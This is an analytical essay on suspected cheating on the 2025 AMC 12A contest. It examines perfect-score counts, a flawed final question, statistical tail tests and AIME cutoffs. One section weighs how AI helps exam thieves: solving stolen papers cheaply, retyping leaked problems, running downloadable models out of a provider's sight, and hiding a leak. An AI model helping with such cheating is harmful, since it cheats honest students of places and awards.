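| 2025 | 150 | 127.5 | 145.5 | 127.5 |

(The 130 for fall 2021 must be a slip, since every possible score is a multiple of 1.5.)

On the 12B, the top 1% line rose by 6 points, to 145.5, so not all of the roughly 160 students in the top 1% had perfect scores. The number who did could have been anywhere from a few dozen to nearly 160, so the 12B line is much weaker evidence than the 12A line.

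The top 5% lines also rose, by 16.5 points on the 12A and 13.5 on the 12B. A couple of hundred extra perfect scores cannot explain this. Without them, the 12A line would have fallen on the student ranked about 1,230th instead of 1,020th, which would probably have lowered it by about 3 points. Either many other students cheated but scored below 150, or something else raised scores as well.

### Did ordinary scores rise too?

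If the 2025 paper was easier, ordinary students should also have done better. The Saratoga Falcon ruled out an easier paper because, it said, the rest of the distribution had stayed roughly the same. The anonymous campaigner interviewed by El Estoque made a similar argument about earlier years. He said the mean, the median and the middle of the graph had changed little between 2018 and 2023, while very high and perfect scores had become more common. He called this suspicious but not definitive, and his comparison ends two years before the 2025 contest.

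The 2025 averages contradict the Falcon. According to Pengi, the average rose from 56.6 in 2024 to 64.44 on the 12A, and from 61.72 to 65.99 on the 12B. Cheating among top scorers could explain only a little of this rise. If 250 students had moved from an average score to a perfect one, the 12A average would have risen by about 1.1 points, but it rose by nearly 8.

Some of the hardest questions had fairly short solutions. Problem 24 asked for the radius r of a circle with twelve circles of radius 1 around it, each touching its neighbors and the central circle. The solution takes a few lines in *2025 AMC 12A Solutions*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, a teaching company founded by a former coach of the US olympiad team. The centers of two neighboring small circles are 2 apart, and each is r + 1 from the center of the middle circle, so (r + 1) sin 15° = 1. A well-prepared student could do this quickly.

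By a rough calculation, an exam that was 8 points easier for everyone would turn the old record of 46 perfect scores into about 80, far fewer than 250. On the 2024 12A, 5% of students scored at least 111 and 1% scored at least 135, so the share of students reaching a given score fell to a fifth over 24 points. If the share falls by the same proportion with each point, making the exam 8 points easier multiplies the number of students above any high score by the cube root of 5, or about 1.7.

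The same method gives an estimate for the top 5%, who scored 127.5 or more in 2025. At the 2024 rate, about 340 students in a field of 20,438 would have scored that high, but about 1,020 did. An easier paper would raise the expected number to about 580, leaving about 440 students unexplained. Some of them may have cheated without aiming for a perfect score. But the paper may also have been easier for strong students in particular, which this calculation would miss.

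Comparing 2025 with 2024 favors the innocent explanation, because the 2024 12A average was unusually low. Pengi gives an average of 62.54 for the 2023 12A, about 2 points below the 2025 average, but the top 5% line rose by 15 points between those two years. The 2023 average may be unreliable, because Pengi's award lines for that exam differ from Areteem's and several of Pengi's older AMC 12 entries repeat AMC 10 figures.

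### The flawed last question

A mistake on the 12A may have increased the number of perfect scores. Problem 25 had no correct answer among its five choices.

The question concerned functions of the form P(x)/Q(x), where P and Q are cubic polynomials with leading coefficient 1 and all their roots are among the numbers 1 to 5. It asked how many such functions are zero or negative on exactly a closed interval from a to b and an open interval from c to d, with a < b < c < d. The function must be zero at a and b, so these are roots of P, and undefined at c and d, so these are roots of Q. P and Q each have one factor left over, and these must cancel.

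The canceled factor can correspond to the fifth number, which is not an endpoint. That number must lie outside both intervals, which leaves 3 possible functions. The factor can also repeat one of Q's roots, c or d. There are five ways to choose the four endpoints and two ways to choose the repeated root, which makes 10 pairs of polynomials. But repeating c gives the same function as repeating d, so these 10 pairs produce only 5 functions. In total there are 13 pairs of polynomials and 8 functions. The answer choices were 7, 9, 11, 12 and 13.

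Areteem's *2025 AMC 10A & AMC 12A Answer Key Released* (2025) pointed out the mistake the day after the exam. It treated 13 as the intended answer, but the MAA's response was not yet known. Two later accounts, both from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, disagree. Its solutions said the official key had kept 13, but a newer page, *2025 AMC 12A Problem 25*, calls 13 a provisional answer and says the problem was "voided." Neither quotes the MAA or explains how it awarded the points.

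Judging by the award lines, the MAA probably voided the question by giving everyone 6 points for it, so a student with the first 24 right received 150. If it had simply removed the question, the highest score would have been 144. If it had rescaled the other 24 questions to a total of 150, no student could have scored exactly 127.5.

This could have made a large difference, because students with 24 right answers normally outnumber those with 25. On the 2011 AMC 10A, 16 students had perfect scores and 53 had 24 right. On the 10B, the numbers were 26 and 65. If all the students with 24 right had missed the same question, and the MAA had then given everyone credit for it, perfect scores would have risen about fourfold, to 69 on the 10A and 91 on the 10B. The same rate of increase as on the 10A would raise the AMC 12A's old record of 46 perfect scores to about 200, or to about 120 if only half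 of the students with 24 right had missed that question.

Free points would also account for much of the rise in the 12A average, since students gained 4.5 points if they had left the question blank and 6 if they had answered it wrong. An easier paper would then account for perhaps 3 points of the rise, enough to raise the extreme estimate from 200 to about 240. The innocent explanations therefore come close to Tatler's minimum of 250 only if almost every assumption favors them, and they fall well short of Javeri's figure. They also don't explain the file of real 12A problems that Tatler found on Discord.

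If the MAA kept 13 as the correct answer to Problem 25, the perfect scores are much more suspicious. A student who solved the problem correctly would have found 8, which was not among the choices, so perfect scores should have been rarer than usual. Tatler and The Saratoga Falcon cited the number of perfect scores as evidence of cheating without discussing Problem 25, though its scoring may be the most important innocent explanation.

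The top 1% and top 5% cutoffs on the 12B also reached their highest levels since at least 2020. Problem 25 was not on that exam, so something else must have raised those scores.

### Preparation and a smaller field

Stronger competition, Pengi's explanation for the 2025 results, does not fit the scores well. Many students prepare intensively, but preparation normally improves over several years, and the number of perfect scores on the 12A jumped in one contest to more than five times its previous record. Better preparation should also have raised scores on the AMC 10, where much of the same training applies. Average scores there fell, from 58 to 57.13 on the 10A and from 61.77 to 57 on the 10B. The top 1% cutoffs, 136.5 and 133.5, were close to those of the previous two years.

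The AMC 10 results also count against the idea that cheating was equally common on every exam. Sellers offered the AMC 10 too. The top 1% on the 10A was about 316 students, so a couple of hundred more perfect scores would have noticeably raised the top 1% cutoff. Either fewer students bought that exam, or the buyers settled for lower scores.

The AMC 12 has also become much smaller. The MAA's *2005 AMC 12 A & B General Statistics* gives 83,728 official participants on the 12A and 44,303 on the 12B. By 2025, participation in the 12A had fallen by about three-quarters. If the students who stopped taking it were mostly weaker, the average score would rise and the top 1% would be a more select group.

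This could help explain why the award lines rose over two decades. It does not explain the number of perfect scores, because losing weaker students does not raise anyone else's score. A smaller field can raise the percentage of students with 150, but the number should stay the same or fall unless more strong students enter. Such a slow change also seems unlikely to have produced a jump in 2025.

### How a tail test works

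Scores from different years are hard to compare because the exams differ. A tail test partly avoids this problem by using scores from only one exam. An analyst fits a smooth curve to a range where most scores are presumably honest, then extends it upward to predict how many students should have reached each high score. The excess is the actual number minus the prediction. If the curve predicts 40 perfect scores and 250 students have one, the excess is 210. An easier exam should raise ordinary scores too, so the fitted curve already accounts for at least part of its effect.

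An anonymous analyst applied this kind of test to both versions of the AMC 12 from 2022 to 2025. The analyst treated scores up to 109.5 as safe, fitted five types of curve to them, and combined the curves into one prediction. The analyst also applied a standard statistical correction meant to keep false alarms to about 1% of the scores flagged. The test found an excess of 215 scores on the 2025 12A (1.05% of the field) and 41 on the 12B (0.25%). It found none on any of the six earlier exams.

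The result for the 12A agrees fairly well with the reported counts. If all 215 were perfect scores, subtracting them from the 250 to 300 students who scored 150 leaves 35 to 85 who would have been expected anyway. That range includes the old record of 46 and the estimate of about 80 for an easier exam.

The exact number is less reliable than it looks. A score of 150 is more than 40 points above the highest score used to fit the curves, and curves that agree closely on ordinary scores can differ greatly in that range. The analyst's method also weighted the curves very differently across exams, giving one type 33% of the weight on the 2023 12A and 93% on the 2024 12A. The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the combined curve is right.

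The maximum score is 150, even for students who could have answered harder questions, so an easy paper can produce a cluster at the top without any cheating. One petition supporter quoted by Tatler complained of an "abnormal bimodal distribution," meaning a graph with two peaks. A second peak at 150 is suspicious, but if the MAA gave everyone credit for Problem 25, part of that peak would have appeared even if nobody had cheated.

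The analyst labeled the excess scores "confirmed anomalies" and, in parentheses, "cheaters." The test can support "confirmed anomalies" only if the curve is correct. It cannot support "cheaters" at all, because it measures how many scores are unexpected, not how students earned them.

### What the test misses

The 2023 12A is the strongest reason to distrust a clean result. It had circulated online for days before the exam, yet the test for cheating found no excess. It is very unlikely that nobody used the questions, so the test must have missed some cheating.

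The reason is partly where the cheats' scores fall. Suppose 100 students buy the answers and all score 150 in a year when 30 perfect scores would be normal. The number of perfect scores more than quadruples, which anyone looking at the graph will notice. If the same 100 students instead score between 127.5 and 145.5, they join about 340 others who would normally score at least 127.5. That total rises by less than a third, about as much as if the test had been 4 points easier. A curve extended that far could easily be wrong by the same amount.

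Cheats who score 109.5 or below are even harder to detect. The analyst assumed that scores in that range were honest, so these students' scores help set the curve used to detect cheating. Both 2025 AIME cutoffs fell in this range, so a buyer who wants only an invitation can stay within it by deliberately leaving several questions blank. The 256 excess scores found in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of the total number of buyers, even if cheating produced every one of them. The finding of no excess in 2024 is equally weak evidence that the contest was free of cheating that year.

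The test is no better at identifying individual cheaters. If 215 of 300 perfect scores were false, a randomly chosen student with a perfect score would have a 72% chance of being a cheater. With 250 perfect scores, the chance would be 86%. But an honest 150 and a bought one look the same on the graph, and disqualifying everyone with a perfect score would punish between 35 and 85 honest students, including some of the best young mathematicians in the country.

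To tell them apart, the MAA needs evidence about each student. Besides looking at earlier years, it could compare a student's 12A score with their score on the 12B eight days later or on the AIME, though sellers offered those exams too. Investigators of multiple-choice tests often look for students who gave the same wrong answers. That method could expose buyers of a faulty answer key, but students with perfect scores have no wrong answers to compare.

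## What does AI add to a stolen exam?

The Free Press blamed AI for the surge in perfect scores. The subtitle of Javeri's article ends, "Then AI came along." The argument behind this claim, as quoted in Tatler, is that dishonest supervisors used to steal tests and sell them online, but with AI a stolen exam "can be instantly solved" and sold with the answers.

That argument is only about solving the exam. Someone must also obtain the paper, copy it and get it to buyers, and the buyers must then use the answers in a supervised room. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

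### Obtaining and copying the paper

AI plays no part in the bribery, impersonation and sham registrations that Tatler described. Some sellers said they registered as math circles with large memberships because that got them the paper a day or two early. A language model could help write a convincing website or a letter from a made-up director, but neither Tatler nor Javeri's published claims mention a seller doing this. Even with that help, someone would have to get past the MAA's checks or corrupt a person who already had.

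Direct evidence that AI was used in the copying comes from the 2026 olympiads, not the AMC. Danny Shi, a University of Washington mathematician who directed the Washington State site, noticed that the leaked problems were typeset differently from the originals, so someone had probably retyped them. The newspaper Tatler verified that Anthropic's AI model Claude had generated at least one of the leaked copies, but did not explain how it knew. A retyped copy does not show that Claude also solved the problems.

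An AI model can turn a photograph of a page of formulas into clean text much faster than a person can type it. The speed matters most when an exam is already under way and the seller has only a phone picture, and less for an AMC paper taken from a competition manager's account, which is already a clean, printable file. Retyping would also remove any hidden mark that could identify the site a copy came from, although Tatler did not report that sellers did it for that reason.

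### When could models solve such a paper?

A model that answers an old contest question may be repeating a solution from the text it was trained on, much of which comes from the web. The questions on a stolen exam are new, so the best evidence on whether AI can solve them comes from tests on new contests.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by testing models on contest problems within a few hours or days of the contest, before a company is likely to have trained a model on them. Each model attempts each problem four times and its score is the average, so one lucky answer earns only a quarter of the credit. A program compares the final answers with the official ones, a second model checks the comparison, and a person looks at any disagreement. For contests that require proofs, two human judges grade each solution.

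Using new problems made a large difference. Balunovic and colleagues used each model's results on the 2025 AIME to predict its score on the 2024 AIME, which was already online, and adjusted for difficulty by comparing how well human contestants did on each exam. Most models beat the prediction by 10 to 20 percentage points, and one beat it by nearly 60. Even a new contest can include familiar problems. The researchers found problems online that were similar to eight of the 30 on the two versions of the 2025 AIME, though most of the eight were easy.

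MathArena has not tested models on the AMC 12. The closest substitute is the AIME, which is harder, with 12 minutes allowed per question instead of three and no answer choices. A model that can reliably solve AIME problems should be able to solve almost everything on the AMC 12.

Models could not do this in 2023. Every model released before September 2024 scored below 10% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a contest for strong high school students. Results improved sharply with OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5, available by August 2025, scored 95% on that year's AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants. It came out months after the exam, so its training data may have included some of the answers.

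The research group Epoch AI sorted MathArena's results by problem difficulty. By 2025, several public models scored more than 95% on AIME problems 1 to 13. On problems 14 and 15, the hardest, GPT-5 averaged 69%, but it solved each at least once in four attempts. Someone who asked the same question several times and compared the answers could therefore do better than that average. So AI could already solve most or all of an AMC 12 about three months before the fall 2025 contest.

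Models have since become good enough that these contests no longer separate the best ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena retired its school contests and moved to questions from new research papers. The testing company Vals AI stopped running the AIME on new models after the top score passed 98% (*AIME*, 2026). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first AI model to earn a perfect score at the IMO came from RedNote, a Chinese company whose social network also carried offers of stolen AMC papers.

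| Contest | Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5 | 95% | Balunovic and colleagues |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 97% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| USAMO 2025 | Best model released before the exam | just under 5% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems | 35 of 42 points | Chen |
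| IMO 2026 | RedNote's model | 42 of 42 points | Chen |

Olympiad proofs can still take a great deal of computing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that earned 30 points from the official graders at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The full run on six problems used about 4,800 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. Multiple-choice questions at the level of the AMC take far less.

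### What a seller gains

"Instantly solved" was therefore close to the truth by November 2025, but a seller who trusted a model completely could still have sold a faulty answer key. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would get all 25 right only 28% of the time (0.95^25). With a 99% chance on each question, which is plausible for the easier AMC problems, it would do so 78% of the time.

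The multiple-choice format helps catch mistakes because a wrong result often won't match any of the five choices. This check would have failed on Problem 25 of the 2025 AMC 12A, which was flawed, so even a perfect solver would have had to guess which answer the MAA expected.

Diagrams are another weak point. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on pictures of problems from Math Kangaroo, a contest mainly for younger students. GPT-5.5 scored about 95%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 72%, even though people find this contest much easier than the AIME. Models often made mistakes when they had to reason directly about an image instead of first describing it in words. A seller in 2025 had good reason to check AI answers to any question with a complicated figure.

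This may be why sellers were still paying former olympiad contestants, who often used AI themselves. These contestants could also write clearer solutions or make the product sound more trustworthy to buyers. The messages Tatler reviewed show that AI did some of the work, but not how much or whether any seller relied on AI alone.

Strong students can solve a stolen AMC 12 without AI. In an ordinary year, a few dozen high school students get every question right in the 75 minutes allowed. A former IMO qualifier who received the file the day before could solve it that evening and check the answers by the next morning. AI might save a seller an hour or two, which matters little with a day to spare. AI would matter much more to a seller who got photographs during the exam and wanted to get answers to students starting later in the testing window.

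AI costs very little compared with the price of the answers. In the 2025 MathArena tests, running GPT-5 on a contest cost $4.83 on average, and running Grok 4 Fast, which was almost as accurate, cost 18 cents. These contests had 30 to 40 problems each, most of them presumably harder than AMC questions. Even GPT-5 would have cost a seller only a small part of the money from the first sale. Tatler does not report what the human solvers earned, but a seller with dozens of customers could spread that cost over all of them, so the saving from using AI mattered most to small sellers.

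AI probably makes a bigger difference to who can become a seller. A thief who could not solve the hardest questions once had to find someone who could and who would keep quiet about it. That person could report the thief, demand more money or start a rival business. A thief with an AI model does not need a partner. An AI company would have trouble telling a request to solve a contest problem from a request for homework help, and it could not see the request at all if the seller ran a downloadable model. One such model, GPT OSS 120B, scored 90% on the 2025 AIME.

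AI could make a theft harder to discover, and the 2023 leak is a plausible example. A competition manager heard about it within hours because a user had asked for solutions on the AoPS forums. If the user really wanted solutions, a capable model could have provided them in private, and the manager might never have heard about the leak. The user may have had other reasons for posting, however.

### Distribution and the exam room

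AI makes a stolen paper nearly as useful as a full answer key, because a weak student who gets only the questions, perhaps from a friend, can now have them solved at home for almost nothing. AI has little to do with how the answers reach buyers. Tatler found sellers advertising their Discord servers in YouTube Shorts, on Reddit and in other online forums, which would work just as well for answers that a person had written.

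During the exam, a student with stolen answers only needs to remember 25 letters. AI could help a careful cheat prepare by writing out full solutions to study and partly reproduce on scratch paper. That would weaken checks like the one the contest organizer at Rutgers considered in 2023.

A student with a hidden phone can cheat without a stolen exam. In the past, this required an accomplice who could solve the problems quickly, but now a photograph and an AI app might be enough. On the digital AMC, a student could also use AI in a second browser tab if the manager doesn't notice. Shi told Tatler that students at some 2026 olympiad sites had photographed problems in bathrooms to send to someone else. Neither Tatler nor El Estoque documented a student using AI during the AMC 12, so it is unknown how often this happens.

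### Why was 2025 different from 2023?

The contest's history seems at first to support the case against AI. In November 2023, the questions from the 12A were on public forums four days early, but models were still poor at contest mathematics, and the number of perfect scores stayed within its usual range. In November 2025, the exam leaked again, models could solve it, and there were more than 250 perfect scores. The Saratoga Falcon wrote that most AMC 10 and 12 exams of the past five years had leaked to some extent. It didn't list the exams, but if it is right, leaks alone were not enough to produce such a jump.

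The trouble with this argument is that cheats in 2023 already had answers. Many of the people who saw the questions online were presumably good at contest problems, and the video posted on exam day gave every solution, so students who wanted a perfect score could have got one without AI.

The anomalies at Rutgers suggest that the 2023 leak may have affected scores more than the number of perfect papers shows. According to Areteem, the cutoff for the top 1% rose by 10.5 points from 2022 to 2023 on both the 12A and the 12B, even though nobody confirmed a leak of the 12B. Easier exams or stronger contestants could therefore account for the whole rise on the 12A.

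Cheats might have avoided perfect scores in 2023 for several other reasons. The leak was public knowledge before the exam, so anyone with the answers had good reason to miss a few questions on purpose. Some students may have seen only part of the paper. Stuyvesant, a school with many strong contestants, canceled its sitting. In 2025 the buyers had no such public warning and were paying for complete sets of answers.

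The market had also become larger and more organized by 2025. AI may have helped some sellers enter the business, but seeing earlier sellers make money would have helped too. The 12A also had its flawed last question and may have been easier, and either could have added perfect scores without cheating. A comparison of two years cannot separate these causes. Javeri, as quoted in Tatler, compares fewer than 30 perfect scores on the 12A in 2022 with well over 300 in 2025, which leaves out the most useful year.

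A better test is to compare exams that students took in the same month. The models of November 2025 could presumably solve the AMC 10 at least as easily as the AMC 12, and sellers offered both. Yet by Pengi's figures, the score needed to reach the top 1% on the 10A was no higher than in 2023. The anonymous analyst's tail test found about five times as many excess scores on the 12A as on the 12B. AI was equally available for all these exams, so it cannot explain why one of them had so many more perfect scores. Better candidate explanations are how far each stolen file spread, which exams buyers wanted most, and how the MAA scored Problem 25.

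The fall 2024 contest is less informative. OpenAI's first reasoning models were already out, and the same analyst found no excess of high scores. But those models were weaker than the ones available a year later, and few sellers may have thought of using them yet.

Sellers who employed former olympiad contestants could have delivered the 12A answers in time without AI, so solving the exam was probably not AI's main contribution to the 2025 scores. AI may have mattered more by enabling people without such contacts to sell answers, and by letting people who received only the questions get answers to them. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many of the answers came from sellers without a human solver, which Tatler's messages do not show.

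### A student's contrary view

Some contestants doubt that AI has done much harm. Beckett Bradford, a high school student in New York City, makes this case in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Bradford accepts that AI can now solve most or all of the problems at the IMO, but argues that it has not "caused a crisis in contest integrity" or greatly improved students' abilities. Bradford makes an exception for a Canadian take-home test, but says that results at supervised contests have been "more or less unaffected."

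The argument rests mainly on what Bradford has seen among fellow contestants. Students use AI to study, often instead of a search engine when they are stuck on an old problem with no published solution. Bradford once spent about forty minutes solving an original problem, then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes. That kind of help is useful to someone practicing at home, but a student can't get it in an exam room where a supervisor has collected the phones.

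The strongest part of Bradford's case is the difference between supervised and take-home tests. If the questions stay secret and contestants leave their phones outside, a model's ability to solve the exam doesn't help them. The 2025 AMC 10 results fit this view fairly well, since they showed no jump at the top.

"More or less unaffected" is too generous a description of supervised contests as a whole. The AMC 12A was supervised, and far more students got perfect scores than in any earlier year. Supervision works only if students first see the questions in the room, and Tatler's file shows that some could have seen them the day before. Bradford offers no score data to counter this, and buyers would be unlikely to tell other contestants what they had done.

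Bradford could still be right about AI. The jump on the 12A is strong evidence that something went wrong with that exam, but much weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because a theft with human solvers could have produced a similar result. In Bradford's experience, models that solve olympiad problems well are poor at writing good ones. If that also holds for AMC problems, AI has made a stolen paper much easier to solve without making it much easier for the MAA to write a spare.

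## Who is harmed by bought scores, and are students leaving?

When the MAA chooses AIME entrants by rank, a student who buys a place takes it from someone else. Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, told Tatler that the MAA now sets the cutoff to admit a fixed percentage of competitors. More high scores therefore raise the cutoff.

Suppose 20,000 students take an exam and the top 2,000 earn an invitation. If 300 students who would have finished below 2,000th buy the answers and make the cutoff, only 1,700 places remain for everyone else. The honest students who would have ranked 1,701st to 2,000th lose their invitations.

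The only students who lose AIME places to buyers are 300 people near the cutoff, and none of them can prove that they would have got in. The student ranked 50th still qualifies, and the student ranked 2,500th would have missed out anyway. The 300 lose their places whether the buyers scored 150 or barely qualified. A buyer who could have qualified honestly takes nobody's AIME place, but may still take someone's award.

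If the MAA disqualifies a cheater before it sets the cutoff, the next honest student can take that place. If it acts later, the place probably stays empty, because under MAA policy the cutoffs do not change after they are announced. The MAA has not said when it made its disqualifications in the 2025-26 cycle.

### How far did the cutoffs rise?

Areteem lists these AIME cutoffs for the last four contests.

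| Exam | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12A | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 96 | +10.5 |
| AMC 12B | 81 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 100.5 | +12 |
| AMC 10A | 93 | 103.5 | 94.5 | 105 | +10.5 |
| AMC 10B | 94.5 | 105 | 105 | 99 | −6 |

Tatler reported that the AMC 12 cutoff had jumped by nearly 20 points, the largest one-year increase in the contest's history. Areteem's figures put the one-year increases at only 10.5 and 12 points. The 12B cutoff took three years to rise by 19.5 points.

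Tatler may have had a different cutoff for the 2024 12A. The MAA seems to have revised that year's thresholds, since its *2024-25 AIME Thresholds Are Available* (2025) carries the note "Updated January 6, 2025." Areteem puts the top 1% line on the 2024 12A at 135, but Pengi and a student petition, *Petition to Change Criteria to Ensure Fairness in 2024-2025 USA(J)MO Qualification*, both give 133.5. *Amc 12a 2025 Cutoff Marks*, a junk page of scraped text, includes the subject line "AMC 12A AIME cutoff changed" but no clear figure.

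If the MAA lowered the 2024 cutoff to 76.5, the rise to 96 would be 19.5 points, and Tatler would be right about the size of the increase. A cutoff that low is believable because the average score on the 2024 12A was about 6 points lower than in 2023, yet Areteem lists the same cutoff for both years.

The 2025 cutoffs were not unusually high by older standards. In the MAA tables for 2005 to 2008, the 12A cutoff was 100 in the first two years and 97.5 in the next two. In 2016, students petitioned against a 12B cutoff of 106.5 in *Change the AMC 12B cutoff to 100*. That cutoff was higher than either AMC 12 cutoff in 2025, and it was set long before AI could solve the exam.

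### How many students did the MAA invite?

The MAA's *Information Overview* sets the top 5% as a minimum for AIME invitations from the AMC 12, and since 2020 the cutoff has been low enough to admit more than that. When Areteem asked about the change, the MAA replied that it had "decided to invite more students." Areteem pointed out that this might mean only a higher percentage of a smaller field. *Inside America's Most Prestigious Mathematics Competition*, an article in the student newspaper SHS Maroon, said that cheating scandals had forced the MAA to raise the share of AMC 10 students it invites from 2.5% to 7%, to be fair to honest students. The larger share may well protect some of them, but the MAA began inviting more students three years before the 2023 leak.

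Roughly 3,200 of the 20,438 students who took the 2025 12A, or about 16%, may have reached the cutoff of 96. This rough estimate assumes that half the students scored above the average of about 64, and that the share reaching a given score falls by the same proportion with each point. The cutoff was about halfway between the average and the top 5% line of 127.5, so the estimated share reaching it is √(50% × 5%), or about 16%.

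### How much of the rise did cheating cause?

On the same curve, there are about 120 students per point near the cutoff. If 300 people bought places they would not have earned, they pushed the 12A cutoff up by about 2.5 points. The 215 excess scores in the anonymous analyst's tail test would have raised it by a little under 2 points. Raising it by the full 10.5 points would have taken about 1,500 buyers, or 7% of the field.

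Most of the rise on the 12A therefore probably came from the test itself and how it was scored. The average score rose by nearly 8 points, which seems to be partly because the MAA gave everyone credit for the flawed Problem 25. Adding 2.5 points for cheating gives about 10.5, which accounts for the whole rise, though such a close match is partly luck.

Older results show how much an easier exam can raise scores. The MAA used a fixed cutoff of 100 in both 2005 and 2006. Between those years, the average on the 12A rose from 78.7 to 85.7, and the share of students who qualified doubled from 11% to 22%. To keep the share at 11%, the MAA would have had to raise the cutoff considerably, even with no cheating involved.

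If the 2024 12A cutoff was really 76.5, the cutoff rose by more in 2025. By the same rough method, the MAA would have invited about a fifth of the field in 2024 and 16% in 2025. That reduction could have added around 8 points to the cutoff, far more than 300 buyers would have.

The rise in the 12B cutoff is harder to explain. The exam's average rose by only 4 points, and the 41 excess scores the analyst found would have moved the cutoff by about half a point. More than 7 points of the 12-point rise remain unexplained. The exam may have been easier for strong students in particular, or the MAA may have invited a slightly smaller share of students. Many buyers may also have kept their scores low enough to be believable, which the tail test would miss.

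The AMC 10A cutoff rose by 10.5 points from 2024 to 2025, although the average score fell slightly. Some buyers may have wanted only to qualify, which could explain the rise, but the 2025 cutoff was just 1.5 points above 2023's, so 2024 may have been the unusual year. The cutoff for the 10B, which sellers also offered, fell by 6 points.

Ballard told Tatler that without the more than 250 perfect scores, students who narrowly missed the cutoff "likely would have" reached it. On the 12A, that claim is reasonable for students one or two points short, but much less likely to be true for those who missed by 5 or 10.

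### The students who missed

Gabriel R., a Lakeside student, scored 99 on the 2025 AMC 10A and missed the AIME cutoff by one question. He told Tatler, "My rightful spot in the AIME was stolen from me," and said he had begun to see the whole AMC series as pointless, especially for college applications. He believed 99 would normally have been enough. That score would have qualified on three of the six previous 10A exams in Areteem's table, and on the 2025 10B.

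Cheating could have kept him from qualifying, but only if many students bought the 10A. The rough method used for the 12A gives an estimate of about 600 students who scored between 99 and 105. Removing the cheaters would have lowered the cutoff to 99 only if at least that many of them had qualified. Tatler's evidence doesn't show whether that many students bought the test.

Shuwen Y., another Lakeside student, had taken the contests since fifth grade. She prepared for the AMC 10 for three to four hours a week and missed the cutoff by 4.5 points. She told Tatler that the result made her question the MAA's integrity. She was as angry at the organisers as at the cheats, and the MAA could lose the trust of students like her even if cheating had little effect on their results.

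Students also lost awards. A score of 145.5 on the 12A did not earn the Honor Roll of Distinction in 2025. The same score would have beaten the cutoff by at least 9 points on every 12A from 2020 to 2024.

Tatler exaggerated when it wrote that scores in the 100s would have guaranteed an honor in any earlier year. The cutoff for the top 5% award on the 12A was at least 106.5 in every contest from 2021 to 2024, and 114 in one of them. Every student who scored in the 100s on the 2025 12A still received an AIME invitation.

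Under the old index, a false AMC score could also deprive another student of an olympiad place. According to the 2024-25 qualification petition, a student with nine right answers on the AIME needed 132 on the 12A to reach the USAMO, a score that only 1% of students achieved. A buyer who took the AIME honestly and did fairly well could therefore get into the olympiad because of a bought AMC score.

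For other students, the main harm is to morale. Rohan Agarwal, a sophomore who also teaches younger contestants, told El Estoque that he had studied up to 15 to 20 hours a week at the height of the season. Seeing people with little or no preparation "do suspiciously well" demotivated him. He accepted that some students simply learn quickly, which suggests that bought scores also harm honest newcomers, whose high scores now look suspicious.

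Manish Mishra, co-founder of Random Math, a mathematics school in Cupertino, California, said he had seen many students lose interest in competitive math because of the cheating. He sees many contestants, but he gave no numbers, and his business depends on the contests' reputation. Mishra said cheating also harms the cheaters, because students who get into top universities undeservedly can become isolated and depressed and fail to graduate. He said he had learned this from students he knows at MIT, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

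### The petitions

After the results came out, Heather L petitioned the MAA to adjust the AIME cutoff. The petition, *Respectfully request MAA to review and consider adjusting AIME cutoff threshold*, said that unusual scores were keeping students who had done consistently well in other contests from qualifying. It mentioned "verifiable evidence" from several schools but included none. It gathered 181 signatures, compared with more than 4,500 for the petition over the 2023 leak, though that one began before the exam, when there was still time to act.

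A student at Allen High School in Texas described friends in tears after months of honest study. "Keeping inflated cutoffs is not an anti-cheating strategy," he wrote in a petition comment quoted by Tatler. He had a point, because by the estimate above, lowering the 12A cutoff by 3 points would have admitted almost 400 more students, enough to replace 300 lost places without identifying any cheaters.

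The MAA did not change the cutoffs. One person who wrote to the MAA about the cutoffs received only a two-sentence reply thanking them for their feedback. The MAA's policy against changing announced cutoffs gives students certainty, but if it did revise the 2024 AMC 12A cutoff in January 2025, it has made at least one exception.

### What have universities said?

Universities have said very little about the 2025 cheating. Tatler reported that MIT lets applicants submit AMC results as supplementary material, but MIT's admissions office does not appear to have commented publicly on the cheating or announced any change in how it treats the scores.

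PRIMES, an MIT programme that offers high school students research projects and guided reading in mathematics, already relies on other evidence. It does not ask for AMC or AIME scores. Its *How to Apply* lists qualification for the USAMO or USAJMO as one of four desirable credentials; another is a top grade in a proof-based college course. Applicants for 2027 had to solve a set of problems at home and could use AI if they named the model and rewrote the solution in their own style. PRIMES then interviews shortlisted applicants and may ask about their solutions.

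A student with a bought score would struggle to pass the PRIMES interview, but few universities could interview every applicant that way. PRIMES does not present these rules as a response to cheating on the AMC, and it does not choose MIT's undergraduates.

Mishra wants admissions offices to verify AIME and olympiad scores and to look for results from other, better-protected contests. Checking an AMC score against the MAA's records would catch a student who made up a number but not one who bought the answers, because the MAA would have recorded the cheater's score as genuine. Comparing results across several contests would be more useful.

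Agarwal hopes that colleges will give the contests less weight. That would reduce the reward for cheating, but it would also make honest students' scores less valuable. The loss would be greatest for students whose schools offer little advanced mathematics and who have few other ways to show their ability.

Ballard, a coach whose school sends about 30 students a year to the AIME, told Tatler that if the cheating continues or gets worse, he would support no longer recognising the AMC as a legitimate demonstration of mathematical aptitude. He said that knowing many others were cheating on a test would "demotivate me for even bothering."

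### Are students leaving?

Javeri wrote that cheating threatened the existence of the top contests. If it were already driving students away from the AMC 12, participation should have fallen sharply in the last few years. Participation has collapsed since 2000, but much of the decline came long before AI could solve the exam.

| Year | AMC 12A entrants | AMC 12B entrants | Schools, 12A |
|---|---|---|---|
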